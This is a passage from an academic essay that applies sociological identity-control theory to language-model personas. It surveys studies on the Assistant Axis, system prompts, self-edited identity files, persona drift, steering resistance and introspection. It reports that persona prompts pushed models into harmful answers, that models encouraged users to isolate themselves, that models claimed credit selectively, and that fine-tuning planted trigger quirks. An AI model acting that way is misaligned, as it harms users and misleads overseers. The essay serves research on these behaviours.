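David Heise's affect control theory offers a more exact way to measure the gap. People rate each role on three scales, called evaluation (goodness), potency (power) and activity (liveliness), which by convention run from −4.3 to +4.3. Each role is then a point in a three-dimensional space. *Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) gives English speakers' average ratings as (1.7, 1.8, 0.5) for a professor and (1.8, 0.7, 1.2) for a student. They see the two as about equally good, but the professor as more powerful and less lively.

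These lasting ratings, or sentiments, play the part of the standard. An event creates a temporary impression, and the theory predicts that impression with equations that researchers fitted to people's ratings of several hundred described events. Deflection is the sum of the squared differences between the two:

D = (sentiment − impression)² for evaluation + the same for potency + the same for activity

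Suppose a professor yells at a student and comes across as (0.7, 0.8, 1.5), which is one point less nice, one point less powerful and one point livelier than people expect. The professor's deflection is 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. If all three points had been in niceness, it would have been 3² = 9, because squaring makes one large departure count for more than several small ones. The full deflection also includes the corresponding figures for the student and the act of yelling.

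The theory predicts that people will act to reduce the deflection. For example, a professor who has just yelled might explain the problem patiently, which people see as more typical of a professor. Hoey and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to do things that cause little deflection, including studies of mock leaders in a business game and of who speaks next in small groups.

That evidence does not clearly show control. Advising a student causes less deflection than yelling at one, but it is also part of a professor's job, so a professor who never thought about how he came across would still advise more than he yelled. Evidence of control has to come from disturbing the impression, as in Powers's test.

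Heise's theory also differs from Burke's on emotion. In Burke's theory the error itself feels bad, whereas in Heise's, someone who receives more praise than their role normally attracts can feel good while the deflection rises, so pleasure can accompany pressure to correct.

### When people enjoy undeserved praise

Burke's theory has trouble explaining how people feel about praise and criticism. In 1987 Swann and three colleagues had people give a speech and then gave them favourable or unfavourable feedback on their social skills. As Kaufman describes the results, people with low self-esteem found the unfavourable feedback more accurate than people with high self-esteem did, but it still depressed them. If feedback that matches a person's identity standard felt good, as the theory holds, the unfavourable feedback should have reassured them.

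Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, pooled research comparing self-verification, the wish for feedback that fits one's self-view, with self-enhancement, the wish for positive feedback. The research included 38 studies of how people judge, attend to and remember feedback. They found that both motives matter but affect different responses. According to Seih and colleagues (2013), feelings follow self-enhancement, while judgements, such as how accurate the feedback is, follow self-verification. People with negative self-views reported feeling better after praise than after criticism, even though the criticism fitted their self-views better.

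The statistical test in this review is also more lenient than Burke's theory requires. Kwang and Swann count a result as self-verification if people with negative self-views prefer praise less strongly than other people do. If people with positive self-views rated praise at 9 and criticism at 3, while people with negative self-views rated them at 7 and 5, the result would count as evidence for both motives, even though both groups prefer praise. Burke's theory predicts that people with negative self-views will prefer the criticism if it is closer to their standard.

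A simple formula can combine the two motives. Let f be the feedback someone receives and s their self-view, both on a ten-point scale, and let a and b be the strengths of self-enhancement and self-verification:

liking = a × f − b × (f − s)²

Liking is highest when f = s + a/(2b), which is always above the self-view. With a self-view of 4, a = 2 and b = 0.5, the most welcome feedback is 6, and feedback of 8 is exactly as welcome as feedback of 4. The resulting curve has the same shape as that of someone who cares only about matching a standard of 6. An experimenter who measured only how much people liked their feedback couldn't tell these cases apart. The person may have two motives, or one loop whose standard is higher than the self-view they report. (The formula is only an illustration and does not come from either side of the debate.)

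In another reply, *Consistency over flattery*, Ayduk and colleagues point out that the evidence on feelings comes entirely from self-reports, which people can consciously control. They measured less deliberate responses, including blood pressure, and report signs of self-verification in them. If the finding holds up, people may enjoy praise that doesn't fit them and still find it stressful.

People's behavior in lasting relationships fits Burke's theory better than their reports of their feelings do. Swann reports a study of college roommates in which students with negative self-views were as eager to leave a roommate who thought too highly of them as students with positive self-views were to leave one who thought too little of them. In a 1994 study that Kwang and Swann describe, people with positive self-views were less intimate with a spouse who judged them either negatively or extremely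 favorably.

The risk of rejection seems to explain part of the difference. Kwang and Swann conclude that people stop seeking accurate criticism when it might mean losing the relationship, and that they prefer it in secure marriages. A critical stranger in a laboratory poses a greater risk of rejection than a critical spouse of twenty years. But if the same error leads to different behaviour depending on what else the person stands to lose, the matching model is less general.

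### New goals

The psychologists Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke raised a broader objection in *Negative Self-Efficacy and Goal Effects Revisited* (2003). A control loop reduces discrepancies, but people also create them. A runner who finishes a marathon in her target time of four hours may decide the next day to aim for three and a half. She has created a new error, which a system that only removes errors would not do. Bandura and Locke argue that people first set themselves a challenge and then work to meet it, and that a feedback loop describes only the second step.

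The usual reply draws on Powers's hierarchy of loops. The runner may also have a higher standard of being someone who keeps improving. Repeating the same time would leave an error at that level, which a harder target reduces. But this reply doesn't explain what sets the higher standard. It also explains the runner's new goal only if researchers can measure her wish to improve before she changes the goal.

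Carver and Scheier's model also contains loops that increase the distance from a reference value, as when a teenager tries to be as unlike his parents as possible. Trettevik notes that Burke's theory has no such loops. These loops don't answer Bandura and Locke's objection anyway, because they explain how people move away from something they dislike but not why the runner picked three and a half hours.

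The objection matters more for some identities than for others. A teacher who sees herself as fair wants to stay fair and probably doesn't plan to become fairer every term. People who see themselves as good students usually want to do better, and Cantwell and Trettevik both studied students. In Trettevik's study, the students' expectations changed after they had progressed faster or slower than expected, so the standard they used to judge their progress changed during the ten weeks.

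## What could serve as an identity standard in a language model

A standard is the value towards which a feedback loop corrects behaviour. A description of a persona can be accurate and play no part in that correction. Suppose the teacher who sees herself as fair also has an inspector's report that describes her as fair. When a pupil accuses her of having favourites, she covers the names on the essays because of her own standard, and she would have done so even if the inspector had never visited.

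To count as an identity standard, a candidate has to pass two tests. If only the candidate is changed, behaviour should settle at the new value, as a room's temperature does when someone turns the thermostat. If something pushes behaviour away while the candidate stays the same, behaviour should return, whatever the direction of the push. There are at least three candidates in a language model: the default character that training left in its weights, the system prompt, and the files about themselves that some long-running agents reread and may edit.

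### The default in the weights

Lu and colleagues looked for the default character in the activations of three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They used 275 roles, including gamer, editor, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under every prompt the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged whether the model in each answer played the role fully, partly while still presenting itself as an AI, or not at all.

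For each role, the researchers averaged the activations from a middle layer of the network across the answers that played the role. The resulting role vector is a list of numbers that represents the model's internal state while it plays that role, such as an oracle. They computed separate vectors for full and partial performances of a role, which gave each model between 377 and 463 vectors.

The next step was principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation among roles. The first direction was very similar in all three models, with characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other.

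The Assistant persona turned out to be at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues had each model answer the same questions as itself, averaged those activations too, and placed the average on a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles. On the first direction it lay 0.03 from the end. On the next nine it lay between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, which is nowhere in particular. They then defined the Assistant Axis directly:

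Assistant Axis = average activation as the Assistant − average of the fully played role vectors

A reply's position on the axis is how far its activations extend in this direction. The axis and the first principal component point in similar directions (their cosine similarity is above 0.71 in the middle layer; 1 would mean the same direction). Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis by subtraction for other models, because the largest difference among roles may not always be closeness to the Assistant.

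Much of the axis already exists in the base model, the network before post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran answers from Gemma's chat version through its base model, they got almost the same principal components. They also used the axis from chat models to steer two base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more completions in which the speaker was a therapist or consultant, and fewer in which the speaker had a religious purpose. With the opening "I would describe myself as", more speakers called themselves friendly, kind or helpful.

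A network seems to learn from human writing how to tell a consultant from a ghost, and post-training then places the chat model near the consultant. The axis provides a scale on which a persona could be measured, which a comparator would need, but a scale alone can't correct a persona that drifts.

### A target or an average

One reason to treat the Assistant's usual position as a target is that all three models sit at the edge of the first direction, whereas a model that merely blended all the characters it had learned would presumably sit somewhere in the middle. Lu and colleagues also write of an "Assistant attractor", based on a conversation in which Qwen began as a crooked information broker and moved back into the Assistant's range after several ordinary requests for explanations.

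However, any collection of replies has an average, whether or not anything pulls replies towards it, so the method would have found an Assistant vector in either case. Its position at the edge is also less surprising than it looks. Every role vector came from a prompt telling the model to be somebody else, so the biggest difference among them may well be how far the model had moved from its default. The broker also came back while answering questions that call for Assistant-like text anyway. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant's region.

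A change in the mix of conversations would move an average but not a target. Suppose a model's coding replies average 10 on some scale of closeness to the Assistant, and its replies in emotional conversations average 4. With nine coding conversations for every emotional one, the overall average is 9.4. With the proportions reversed, it is 4.6. A target of 10 would stay at 10 in both cases, and the emotional replies would show some sign of correction towards it.

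During training, developers adjust the weights to bring the model's answers closer to a target. This is a feedback loop, but most of it lies outside the model, and it stops when training ends. The original target can also be far removed from the finished model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a method in which a text generator is given a constitution, a set of guidelines for the persona, and writes short first-person reflections on ordinary documents. The developers mix these reflections into the pre-training data, and post-training later attaches the assistant to the persona they express, so the finished model needs no copy of the constitution.

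Developers can change the default by training the model further. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models that, after fine-tuning on stories about human characters, took on some of the characters' traits as the Assistant, including oddities such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. Although the default appears to pass the test of the thermostat's dial, the test can't distinguish resetting a standard from reshaping the bowl in which a ball rolls, because changing the weights also changes everything else about the network.

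The test with a push from either side would be more informative. An experimenter could steer a model to be more Assistant-like than usual, then stop steering and see whether its next replies came back down further than the messages alone would bring them. Until someone does this, it is simpler to interpret the axis as an average.

### The system prompt

A system prompt is much easier to change on its own. In his work on the agent Paul, Fraile Navarro recorded that the software fault cut the system prompt from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, removing Paul's description and the accompanying instructions but leaving the conversation of 21 messages intact. In a follow-up, he removed the description partway through each of 5 sessions and then restored it. In every session, the agent treated Paul as somebody else while the description was missing and spoke as Paul again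 once it was back.

Fraile Navarro calls the failure latent identity reversion, because an agent can go back to another identity without visibly changing how it talks. Ten agents that had lost the description said nothing odd in response to a greeting that didn't mention Paul's name, but all ten said they were Claude when asked directly who they were. The 17 agents that had seemed to recover after the user's protest but didn't answer as Paul all said they were Claude, and 4 of them also treated "Paul" as the name of the bot.

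Paul's name and history were in the transcript the whole time. Fraile Navarro therefore distinguishes a represented identity, which the model has information about, from an enacted one, which is the identity that "I" refers to in the model's output. An identity has to be more than represented to serve as a standard. The model could have described Paul, but it wasn't correcting itself towards being Paul.

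The prompt passes the first test, but nobody has properly run the second. The agent never stopped being Paul while its description stayed in place, so there was no deviation to correct. It became Paul again as soon as the description came back, which is consistent with a thermostat being reset, but also with a system that reads the prompt afresh on every turn.

### Files that an agent rereads

An identity file is a document about the agent that is stored outside the model. The surrounding software adds it to the model's input at the start of a session. While the model writes a reply, the file works much like a system prompt. Unlike a system prompt, it lasts from one session to the next, and in some systems the agent can rewrite it.

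Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, count a part of an identity as active only if it can affect the next output, so storing it in a file isn't enough. For example, a privacy rule in an agent's memory can't affect a reply if the software didn't retrieve it. The paper defines two scores over windows of several processing steps. Weak persistence is the share of windows in which each part of the identity is active in at least one step, and strong persistence is the share in which all parts are active in the same step.

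An agent might have its name active at the first step, its role at the second and its privacy rule at the third. Over that window it meets the weak condition, because each item is active at some step, but not the strong one, because the three are never active together. An examiner who asked about name, role and rule one at a time could get three correct answers, even though the agent never had all three active when it acted. Having them active together is necessary for a standard but not sufficient, since a model can read a rule and ignore it.

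Zhao and Zhao (*Identity Is More Than Recall*, 2026) measured the difference between knowing an identity and using it. They wrote sixteen invented profiles, each with a name, a mission, values, a way of addressing a human collaborator and a "parent", the earlier identity from which the agent descends. Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, received each profile as a private file that they reread at the start of every conversation. Each of the 48 combinations of profile and model went through 32 tests.

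In some tests, Zhao and Zhao asked the agent for a single fact. In another, they asked it for four sentences about who it was, where it came from, its purpose and how it addressed its collaborator. They then searched the answers for the exact words in the file.

| Item in the file | Answers to a direct question | Four-sentence self-portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own name | 48 of 48 | 14 of 48 |
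| Parent | 48 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Collaborator's form of address | 48 of 48 | 42 of 48 |

Vague wording partly explains the missing names. On eight of the profiles, Zhao and Zhao replaced "who you are" and the other vague phrases with the names of the items they wanted, and the number of self-portraits with all three items rose from none to seven. Leaving out a parent is also hardly a lapse of character, since many people would answer "where do you come from?" without naming their mother.

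The agents' missing names are more interesting, because 39 of the 48 self-portraits contained another name, the label of the software body in which the agent ran. The agents had also read that label at startup. When Zhao and Zhao substituted a different label in eight cases, the agent's own name appeared in seven self-portraits instead of one. The label and the identity file had each supplied an answer to the question "who are you?", and the agents had mostly used the label, which is closer to a job title.

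Tests that put an agent under pressure matter more to the question of a standard than self-portraits do. Zhao and Zhao gave the agents false parents, role-play requests, and instructions from people who claimed authority. A judging model scored the agents between 53 and 70 percent for resisting, depending on the model and the set of profiles, and between 56 and 83 percent for acting on the values in their identity files. These scores are rough, since a different judge's overall average was 12.5 points lower for the same answers on half the data. The final set of tests also has no score for agents without an identity file, so some of the resistance may come from ordinary training rather than the file.

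### When a custom persona conflicts with the default

A custom persona often requires behaviour that the trained default would avoid, and at the start of a conversation the model tends to follow the persona. When Lu and colleagues gave their models prompts that assigned a character likely to help with harmful requests, between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same kind of request without such a prompt. If the trained default is an identity standard, a paragraph of text can usually override it.

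Over a long conversation, a model assigned a persona drifts back toward its default persona. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, assigned eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, to seven models and ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews about the character, and others were tasks from real users, such as planning a trip to Lyon. The researchers inserted test questions, including a personality inventory, at ten points in each dialogue.

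The models' personality scores moved away from those of the assigned persona and towards those of the same model with no persona, especially in the task dialogues. The models also became more likely to refuse unsafe requests, which again brought them closer to the version without a persona. Even the longest dialogues fit well within each model's context window, so the persona's description was still in the input and losing it can't explain the change.

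If a description's influence weakens as more text follows it, the model can return to its default without a standard pulling it back. Natural hair colour reappears in a similar way when dye washes out, without anything comparing the hair with that colour.

Burke's theory does make a definite prediction for two active standards that disagree. If two loops with high gain act on the same variable, it settles close to the average of their standards, weighted by their gains:

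p ≈ (G₁r₁ + G₂r₂)/(G₁ + G₂)

This follows from the loop equations if the outputs of the two loops are added together. If the trained default is at 10 on a scale of closeness to the Assistant and the assigned character is at 2, behaviour settles near 4 when the character's loop has three times the gain of the default's, near 6 when the gains are equal, and near 8 when the default's loop has three times the gain. A character whose gain falls slowly would therefore fade just as Luz de Araujo and colleagues observed. But a character that merely has less and less influence on the next word would fade in the same way, because a weighted average can produce this pattern without any feedback loops.

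Evidence from a model's internal activations suggests that the two are layered as well as competing. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features that often match recognisable concepts. They compared Gemma 3 4B answering as itself, playing one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy) and writing stories.

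A few features made the model behave more like an assistant when the researchers amplified them. In the middle and later layers, these features were active while the model spoke as itself and, more weakly, while it played a character, but none were active in the stories. Amplifying certain early features could bring the Assistant back even after a character had spoken, so that it discussed how to play Poppy instead of playing her. The finding rests on only eight such features in the early layer and two in the latest, though Danilov and colleagues confirmed the main results on a second model. This evidence suggests that the Assistant remains present when the model plays a character in conversation, but that a character in a story is separate from it.

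Paul fits this picture, since the 17 agents that kept their description and answered as Paul all mentioned the underlying model too. The agents without a description may have gone back to their trained default, as Fraile Navarro says, or they may have just obeyed the instructions that were left. They still had 27,478 characters of system prompt from Claude Code, the software they were running in, and Fraile Navarro also describes Claude as the identity at that level. Repeating the experiment with an empty system prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

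### A steady identity with a changing mood

An identity standard shouldn't treat a persona as being in error because it becomes curt after an hour of insults, since people and characters in good fiction also change in response to events. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Persona Consistency*, propose a criterion they call dynamic persona coherence, which divides a character into an identity layer that never changes and an adaptive layer that responds to events. The adaptive layer contains mood, which changes quickly, and stress and sense of purpose, which change more slowly. Each event raises or lowers these values, so the effects of small humiliations can build up.

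One of their characters is Lisa Chen, an anxious and introverted journalist. When she wins a major award, her mood should go up to 10 out of 10. A model given an ordinary description of Lisa changed her character along with her mood, making her confident and outgoing as well as joyful. When the two layers were kept separate, she was delighted but still full of self-doubt.

Qi and colleagues score each reply by the lower of its marks for identity and the adaptive layer, so portraying mood well can't make up for breaking character. Across five characters and three models, ordinary prompting scored 0.95 out of 1 for stable traits but only 0.57 for mood. The mood score was low partly because the ordinary prompts held mood at a neutral 5 throughout, while the judge marked replies against a mood that changed with events. The trait score is more informative, because it shows that models given only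 a fixed description mostly kept its traits through emotional ups and downs, over runs of about 100 to 150 turns.

This makes the Assistant Axis harder to use as a measure of error. A reply to someone in mourning should probably sound less like a consultant's report than a reply about spreadsheets does. If so, some of the movement that Lu and colleagues record in emotional conversations could be a change of mood in an otherwise intact character. It was clearly more than that when models encouraged users to cut themselves off from other people. A plausible standard for a persona would therefore be a range of acceptable behaviour for each kind of situation, with a few traits, such as honesty, that hold in all of them.

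### How a standard changes

Burke added to his loop a slow drift of the standard towards the perception. This drift changes the standard noticeably only when the gap between them stays open for a long time because the person can't or won't close it by acting differently.

Marriage provides such gaps when, for example, a man who thinks of cooking as his partner's job ends up cooking every evening because of their working hours. In *Identity Change* (2006), Burke followed newly married couples and found that their standards for themselves as husbands or wives shifted over time towards the meanings in their actual situation. Their standards as spouses and their sense of how masculine or feminine they were also influenced each other, as the theory predicts for two identities that are active together and share meanings. Burke didn't control what happened to these couples, so something else in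 their lives may have changed both their circumstances and their standards.

A short equation captures the idea:

r(t+1) = r(t) + λ(p(t) − r(t))

Here r is the standard, p is the perception, and λ is the share of the gap by which the standard moves each turn. Burke's account requires λ to be much smaller than k, the share that behaviour removes. The perception follows the turn-by-turn rule from earlier, with a push d that lowers it:

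p(t+1) = p(t) + k(r(t) − p(t)) − d

Let both start at 10, with k = 0.25, λ = 0.01 and d = 1. The push lasts 50 turns.

| Time | Standard | Perception |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| After 10 turns of pushing | 9.76 | 6.10 |
| After 50 turns of pushing | 8.22 | 4.38 |
| 20 turns after the push stops | 8.08 | 8.07 |

For the first ten turns this looks like a loop with a fixed standard. The gap levels off at 3.85, slightly less than the 4 it would reach if the standard were fixed, while the standard slips by about 0.04 a turn. When the push ends, the perception rises quickly, but only as far as the standard, which is now about 8. The error is then zero, so nothing in the loop pulls towards 10. Returning to 10 would take a push in the other direction or a higher loop that resets the standard.

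The lasting change in the standard is λdN/(k + λ), where N is the number of turns the push lasted. A push of 5 turns would have left the standard at 9.81, so an experimenter who pushed briefly could easily conclude that the standard was fixed. Once the push ends, the standard shifts to close λ/(k + λ) of the remaining gap between it and behaviour, about 4 percent here, and behaviour closes the rest.

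In an ordinary chat, λ is zero for both the weights and the system prompt, since the conversation rewrites neither. For an editable identity file, λ need not be small. An agent that updates its file after every session to match its recent behaviour could have a λ of 0.5 and a k of 0.25. Changes to the file would then close two thirds of any gap between the file and the behaviour. The agent would always match its own description, but the match would be very weak evidence that it was still the agent its developers had set up.

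### Putting an old self-description back

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) describes an agent as a stack of five layers that can change: pre-training, post-training, the agent's description of itself, its memory, and any later changes to its weights. People can easily read and restore the self-description. They can also read the memory, but it is hard to tell how much each entry will influence the agent's behavior. Tallam argues that restoring an earlier self-description may therefore leave in place whatever the agent stored while the changed one was in use.

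To test this, Tallam gave an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini a self-description that called for careful answers and openness about uncertainty, then replaced it with one that called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. Under the second description, the agent had repeated exchanges with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose what to store in its memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory. A judging model scored the agent's answers to five risky and ambiguous tasks, such as deciding whether to install a security patch based on incomplete information.

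| Condition | Decisiveness (the edited trait) | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Tallam uses a hysteresis ratio to measure how much of the shift towards decisiveness remained after the description that caused it was gone. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. The ratio was (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, so about two thirds of the shift remained.

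As with the moving standard, removing the cause didn't restore the old behaviour. But the last column doesn't fit if the description is the standard. In the equation, behaviour and standard converge on a new value once the push stops, whereas Tallam's agent ended up with a large gap between its careful description and its hasty behaviour. Either the agent wasn't correcting itself towards its description, or its working standard included the memory, which still favoured haste. Tallam measured the agent only once after the restoration, so it might still have corrected itself slowly over many later tasks.

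A simpler explanation is that the agent had stored a memory of users who liked quick, confident answers, and might have kept giving such answers whatever its description said about its character. A waiter who stays quiet with a regular who hates small talk isn't a less friendly person. Researchers could test this explanation with an agent that kept the original description throughout and met the same impatient users. If it also scored about 5.4, the memory of what users wanted would explain the whole effect, and the period under the edited description would have had no lasting influence of its own.

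## Whether a model notices that it is out of character

A corrective loop in a language model would need both a standard and a measure of how the model is currently coming across. The model could get this measure from two sources. It processes the whole conversation before each reply, including its own earlier replies, so it might detect an out-of-character remark in the text. It also has some access to its activations from earlier in the conversation, which could hold a record of what it was about to say.

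For Burke's theory, it would be enough for a model to reread its own text. The teacher accused of favouritism judged herself by how her marking looked to the class, without insight into her own brain. But a model is built to continue text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation of an out-of-character passage may also be out of character.

### Getting back on topic

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested whether models recover when steering disrupts their answers. They asked five open models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet. At every token of a model's answer, they amplified one internal feature unrelated to the question. They set the strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A judging model split each response into attempts wherever it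 found an explicit restart, such as "Wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

In one case, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate probability while the researchers amplified a feature for human body positions. It began by describing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again on probability. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75, taking points off the second for a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

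Under steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 percent of its responses, and in 3.8 percent the restart improved the answer. McKenzie and colleagues call such a recovery endogenous steering resistance. The four smaller models recovered this way less than 1 percent of the time. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials, so the restarts are a reaction to steering. These figures exclude cases where a model drifted back to the question without saying so. Restarts were most common at medium steering strengths, because weak steering left the answer on topic and strong steering reduced it to repetitive nonsense.

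### Noticing and resisting

A model might restart because something inside it detects the steering, or just because it reads what it has written. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers and placed them at the start of an unsteered copy's reply, as if the copy had written them. The copy restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, and about 95 percent of its restarts improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in 2 to 3 percent of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

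Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart. That gives the model a perception and at least a rough comparison, since text about body positions is off topic only in relation to the question. The comparison is weak, though. In more than 86 percent of cases, the unsteered copy didn't restart despite a glaring error.

Staying on topic after a correction is a separate problem, because the steering continues. Earlier on-topic text should help by itself, since models tend to continue what they have been writing. To measure how much, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text in 447 episodes. The steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with nothing on topic before it, 30.4 after an unsteered on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction.

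On-topic context thus explains about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the model continuing to work against the steering, or from a correction that names the mistake helping more than an ordinary passage does. Selection could also explain part of this remainder, because a restart counts as resistance only if the second attempt beats the first, so the natural recoveries may be the ones that happened to go well.

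McKenzie and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network involved by comparing activations on questions paired with matching or mismatched answers. They selected 26 features that differed. Setting all 26 to zero lowered the restart rate from 7.4 to 5.5 percent and the rate of successful recovery from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while removing random features of similar activity did not lower either rate. On 20 new questions, successful recoveries fell from 5.0 to 3.8 percent, but with about 240 responses in each condition, the difference is about three responses.

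Before a restart, the 26 features were 4.4 times as active as in responses that stayed on topic, and afterwards they were still 2.1 times as active. An error signal would behave like this in a feedback loop that was still counteracting a push. But some of the features are more active on off-topic text and others on on-topic text, and one has an automatically generated label about acknowledgements in academic papers. McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

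Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a much larger effect, raising the restart rate from 7.4 to 31.7 percent and successful recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. About half of the restarts succeeded with or without the instruction, so the model restarted more often but was no better at recovering once it had restarted. It may have become less tolerant of errors, or just more inclined to write phrases like "wait". Counting restarts under the same instruction without steering would help distinguish these explanations, because a lower tolerance shouldn't produce restarts when there is nothing to correct.

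Training gave a similar result. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on invented answers that each contained an off-topic passage, an acknowledgement of the error and a fresh start. They trained only on the recovery, so that the model wouldn't learn to go off topic. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same. At least with this method, a model can learn to announce corrections without getting better at making them, so a chatbot's apology for being out of character may not mean that it has corrected itself.

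These results concern staying on topic rather than staying in character. The model strayed from a question about probability and returned to probability, and the judge scored only how well it answered. The prompt also states the question plainly, whereas a trait like patience is much vaguer. McKenzie and colleagues excluded features with abstract labels, such as one about turning down a request diplomatically, because models struggle to recognise that kind of steering as abnormal. Character traits are mostly abstract, so models may recover even less often when steered out of character than when steered off topic.

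### Words put in a model's mouth

Telling one's own words from words someone else has inserted is an ability more closely related to identity. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude models a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and replaced the answer with a random word such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually called it an accident.

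Lindsey repeated this while adding a representation of bread to Claude Opus 4.1's activations as it read the sentence, before the inserted answer. The model then often accepted the inserted word as its own and made up a reason for saying it. Adding the representation after the answer had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to judge whether it meant a word partly by an internal record of what it was about to say.

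This comparison has the right general form, but it compares the model's words with a momentary intention rather than a character. A model that has drifted will presumably intend to speak as the character it has drifted into. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen into introducing itself as Alex Carter, its words probably matched its intentions.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B and worked out when it happens. They asked the model to think of a food, started its reply with "Haggis is", and had it report afterwards whether someone had prefilled the reply. Across five subjects, including food and sport, the probability that the model reported a prefill was between 56 and 99 percent. The researchers then replaced the stored activations from the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis (or the equivalent for the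 other subjects). The probability fell below 1 percent in four subjects and to 16 percent in the fifth. The replacement worked even when they made it just before the model's report, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to answer. A feedback controller would have to make it regularly without being asked.

G. and Lindsey also describe a signal that is present even when nobody questions the model. Models predict the next token more confidently when they read their own text than when they read another model's, and most confidently when the text comes from their default Assistant persona. Part of the reason seems to be an internal measure of how surprising each incoming token is, given the model's prediction. More surprise makes the model less certain about what comes next. An out-of-character reply might therefore register as surprising, although G. and Lindsey did not test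 drifting personas. Surprise could then act as an error signal, but nobody has shown that it pulls the model back toward the Assistant.

### Returning without noticing

In people, Burke's theory links noticing a discrepancy to correcting it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured the two separately. They used matters of taste so that a model wouldn't reject inserted text just because it was harmful. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, consistently prefers indie games to blockbusters. The researchers inserted text in favour of blockbusters, recorded whether the model still chose indie games, and asked it whether the inserted text was its own.

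Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9 to 35 percent of the insertions that went against its preferences, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written. But across eight models, recognising an insertion was almost uncorrelated with returning to the original preference (r = 0.08). A writing style unlike their own mainly made models disown the text, while an uncharacteristic opinion mainly made them return to their original preference. When the insertion was a complete earlier answer, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its original preference without recognising the insertion in 28 percent of trials.

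Burke's comparator need not be conscious, so a model may have one even if it returns to character without reporting that it had left. But a simpler explanation is that the model returns without comparing anything, like a ball rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. It tends to choose indie games whenever someone asks, and the researchers had asked again.

Models also rarely object to inserted text unprompted. When Wang and colleagues told them to continue a doctored conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever questioned the inserted text. In one example, the text had the assistant boasting about committing fraud, and Claude Opus 4.5 replied that it would not actually say these things and that it was an AI assistant made by Anthropic. This resembles someone defending an identity, but the model might have rejected a boast about fraud whoever had made it. Some apparent recognition also had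 nothing to do with character. Models picked up on hidden formatting tags, and some were more likely to claim programming work as their own when it had succeeded than when it had failed.

### Disputed access to activations

Researchers disagree about how well models can read their own activations. In another experiment, Lindsey added concepts to Claude Opus 4.1's activations. Under the best settings, the model detected and named the added concept in about 20 percent of trials. It never reported one in 100 trials with nothing added. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a similar signal in three open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also reports no false alarms, and reports that detection was strongest when a model spoke as its trained assistant persona.

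Other attempts were less successful. A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports a failure on a very large open model. Another, *Introspection or entropy?*, compares how much an added concept shifts a model's answers when it is asked whether it detects anything with how much it shifts answers to unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. On average across open models, the two shifts were about the same size, as they would be if the intervention just disturbed the model's answers in general, but some models showed large differences.

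According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), later studies found that models can tell that something has happened much more reliably than they can tell what it was. They also have trouble distinguishing a change to their activations from a change to their input. A signal that shows only that something has changed would be of limited use for keeping a persona stable, because the feedback loop also needs the direction of the error. A persona that has become too stern needs the opposite correction from one that has become too soft.

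### What models say about themselves

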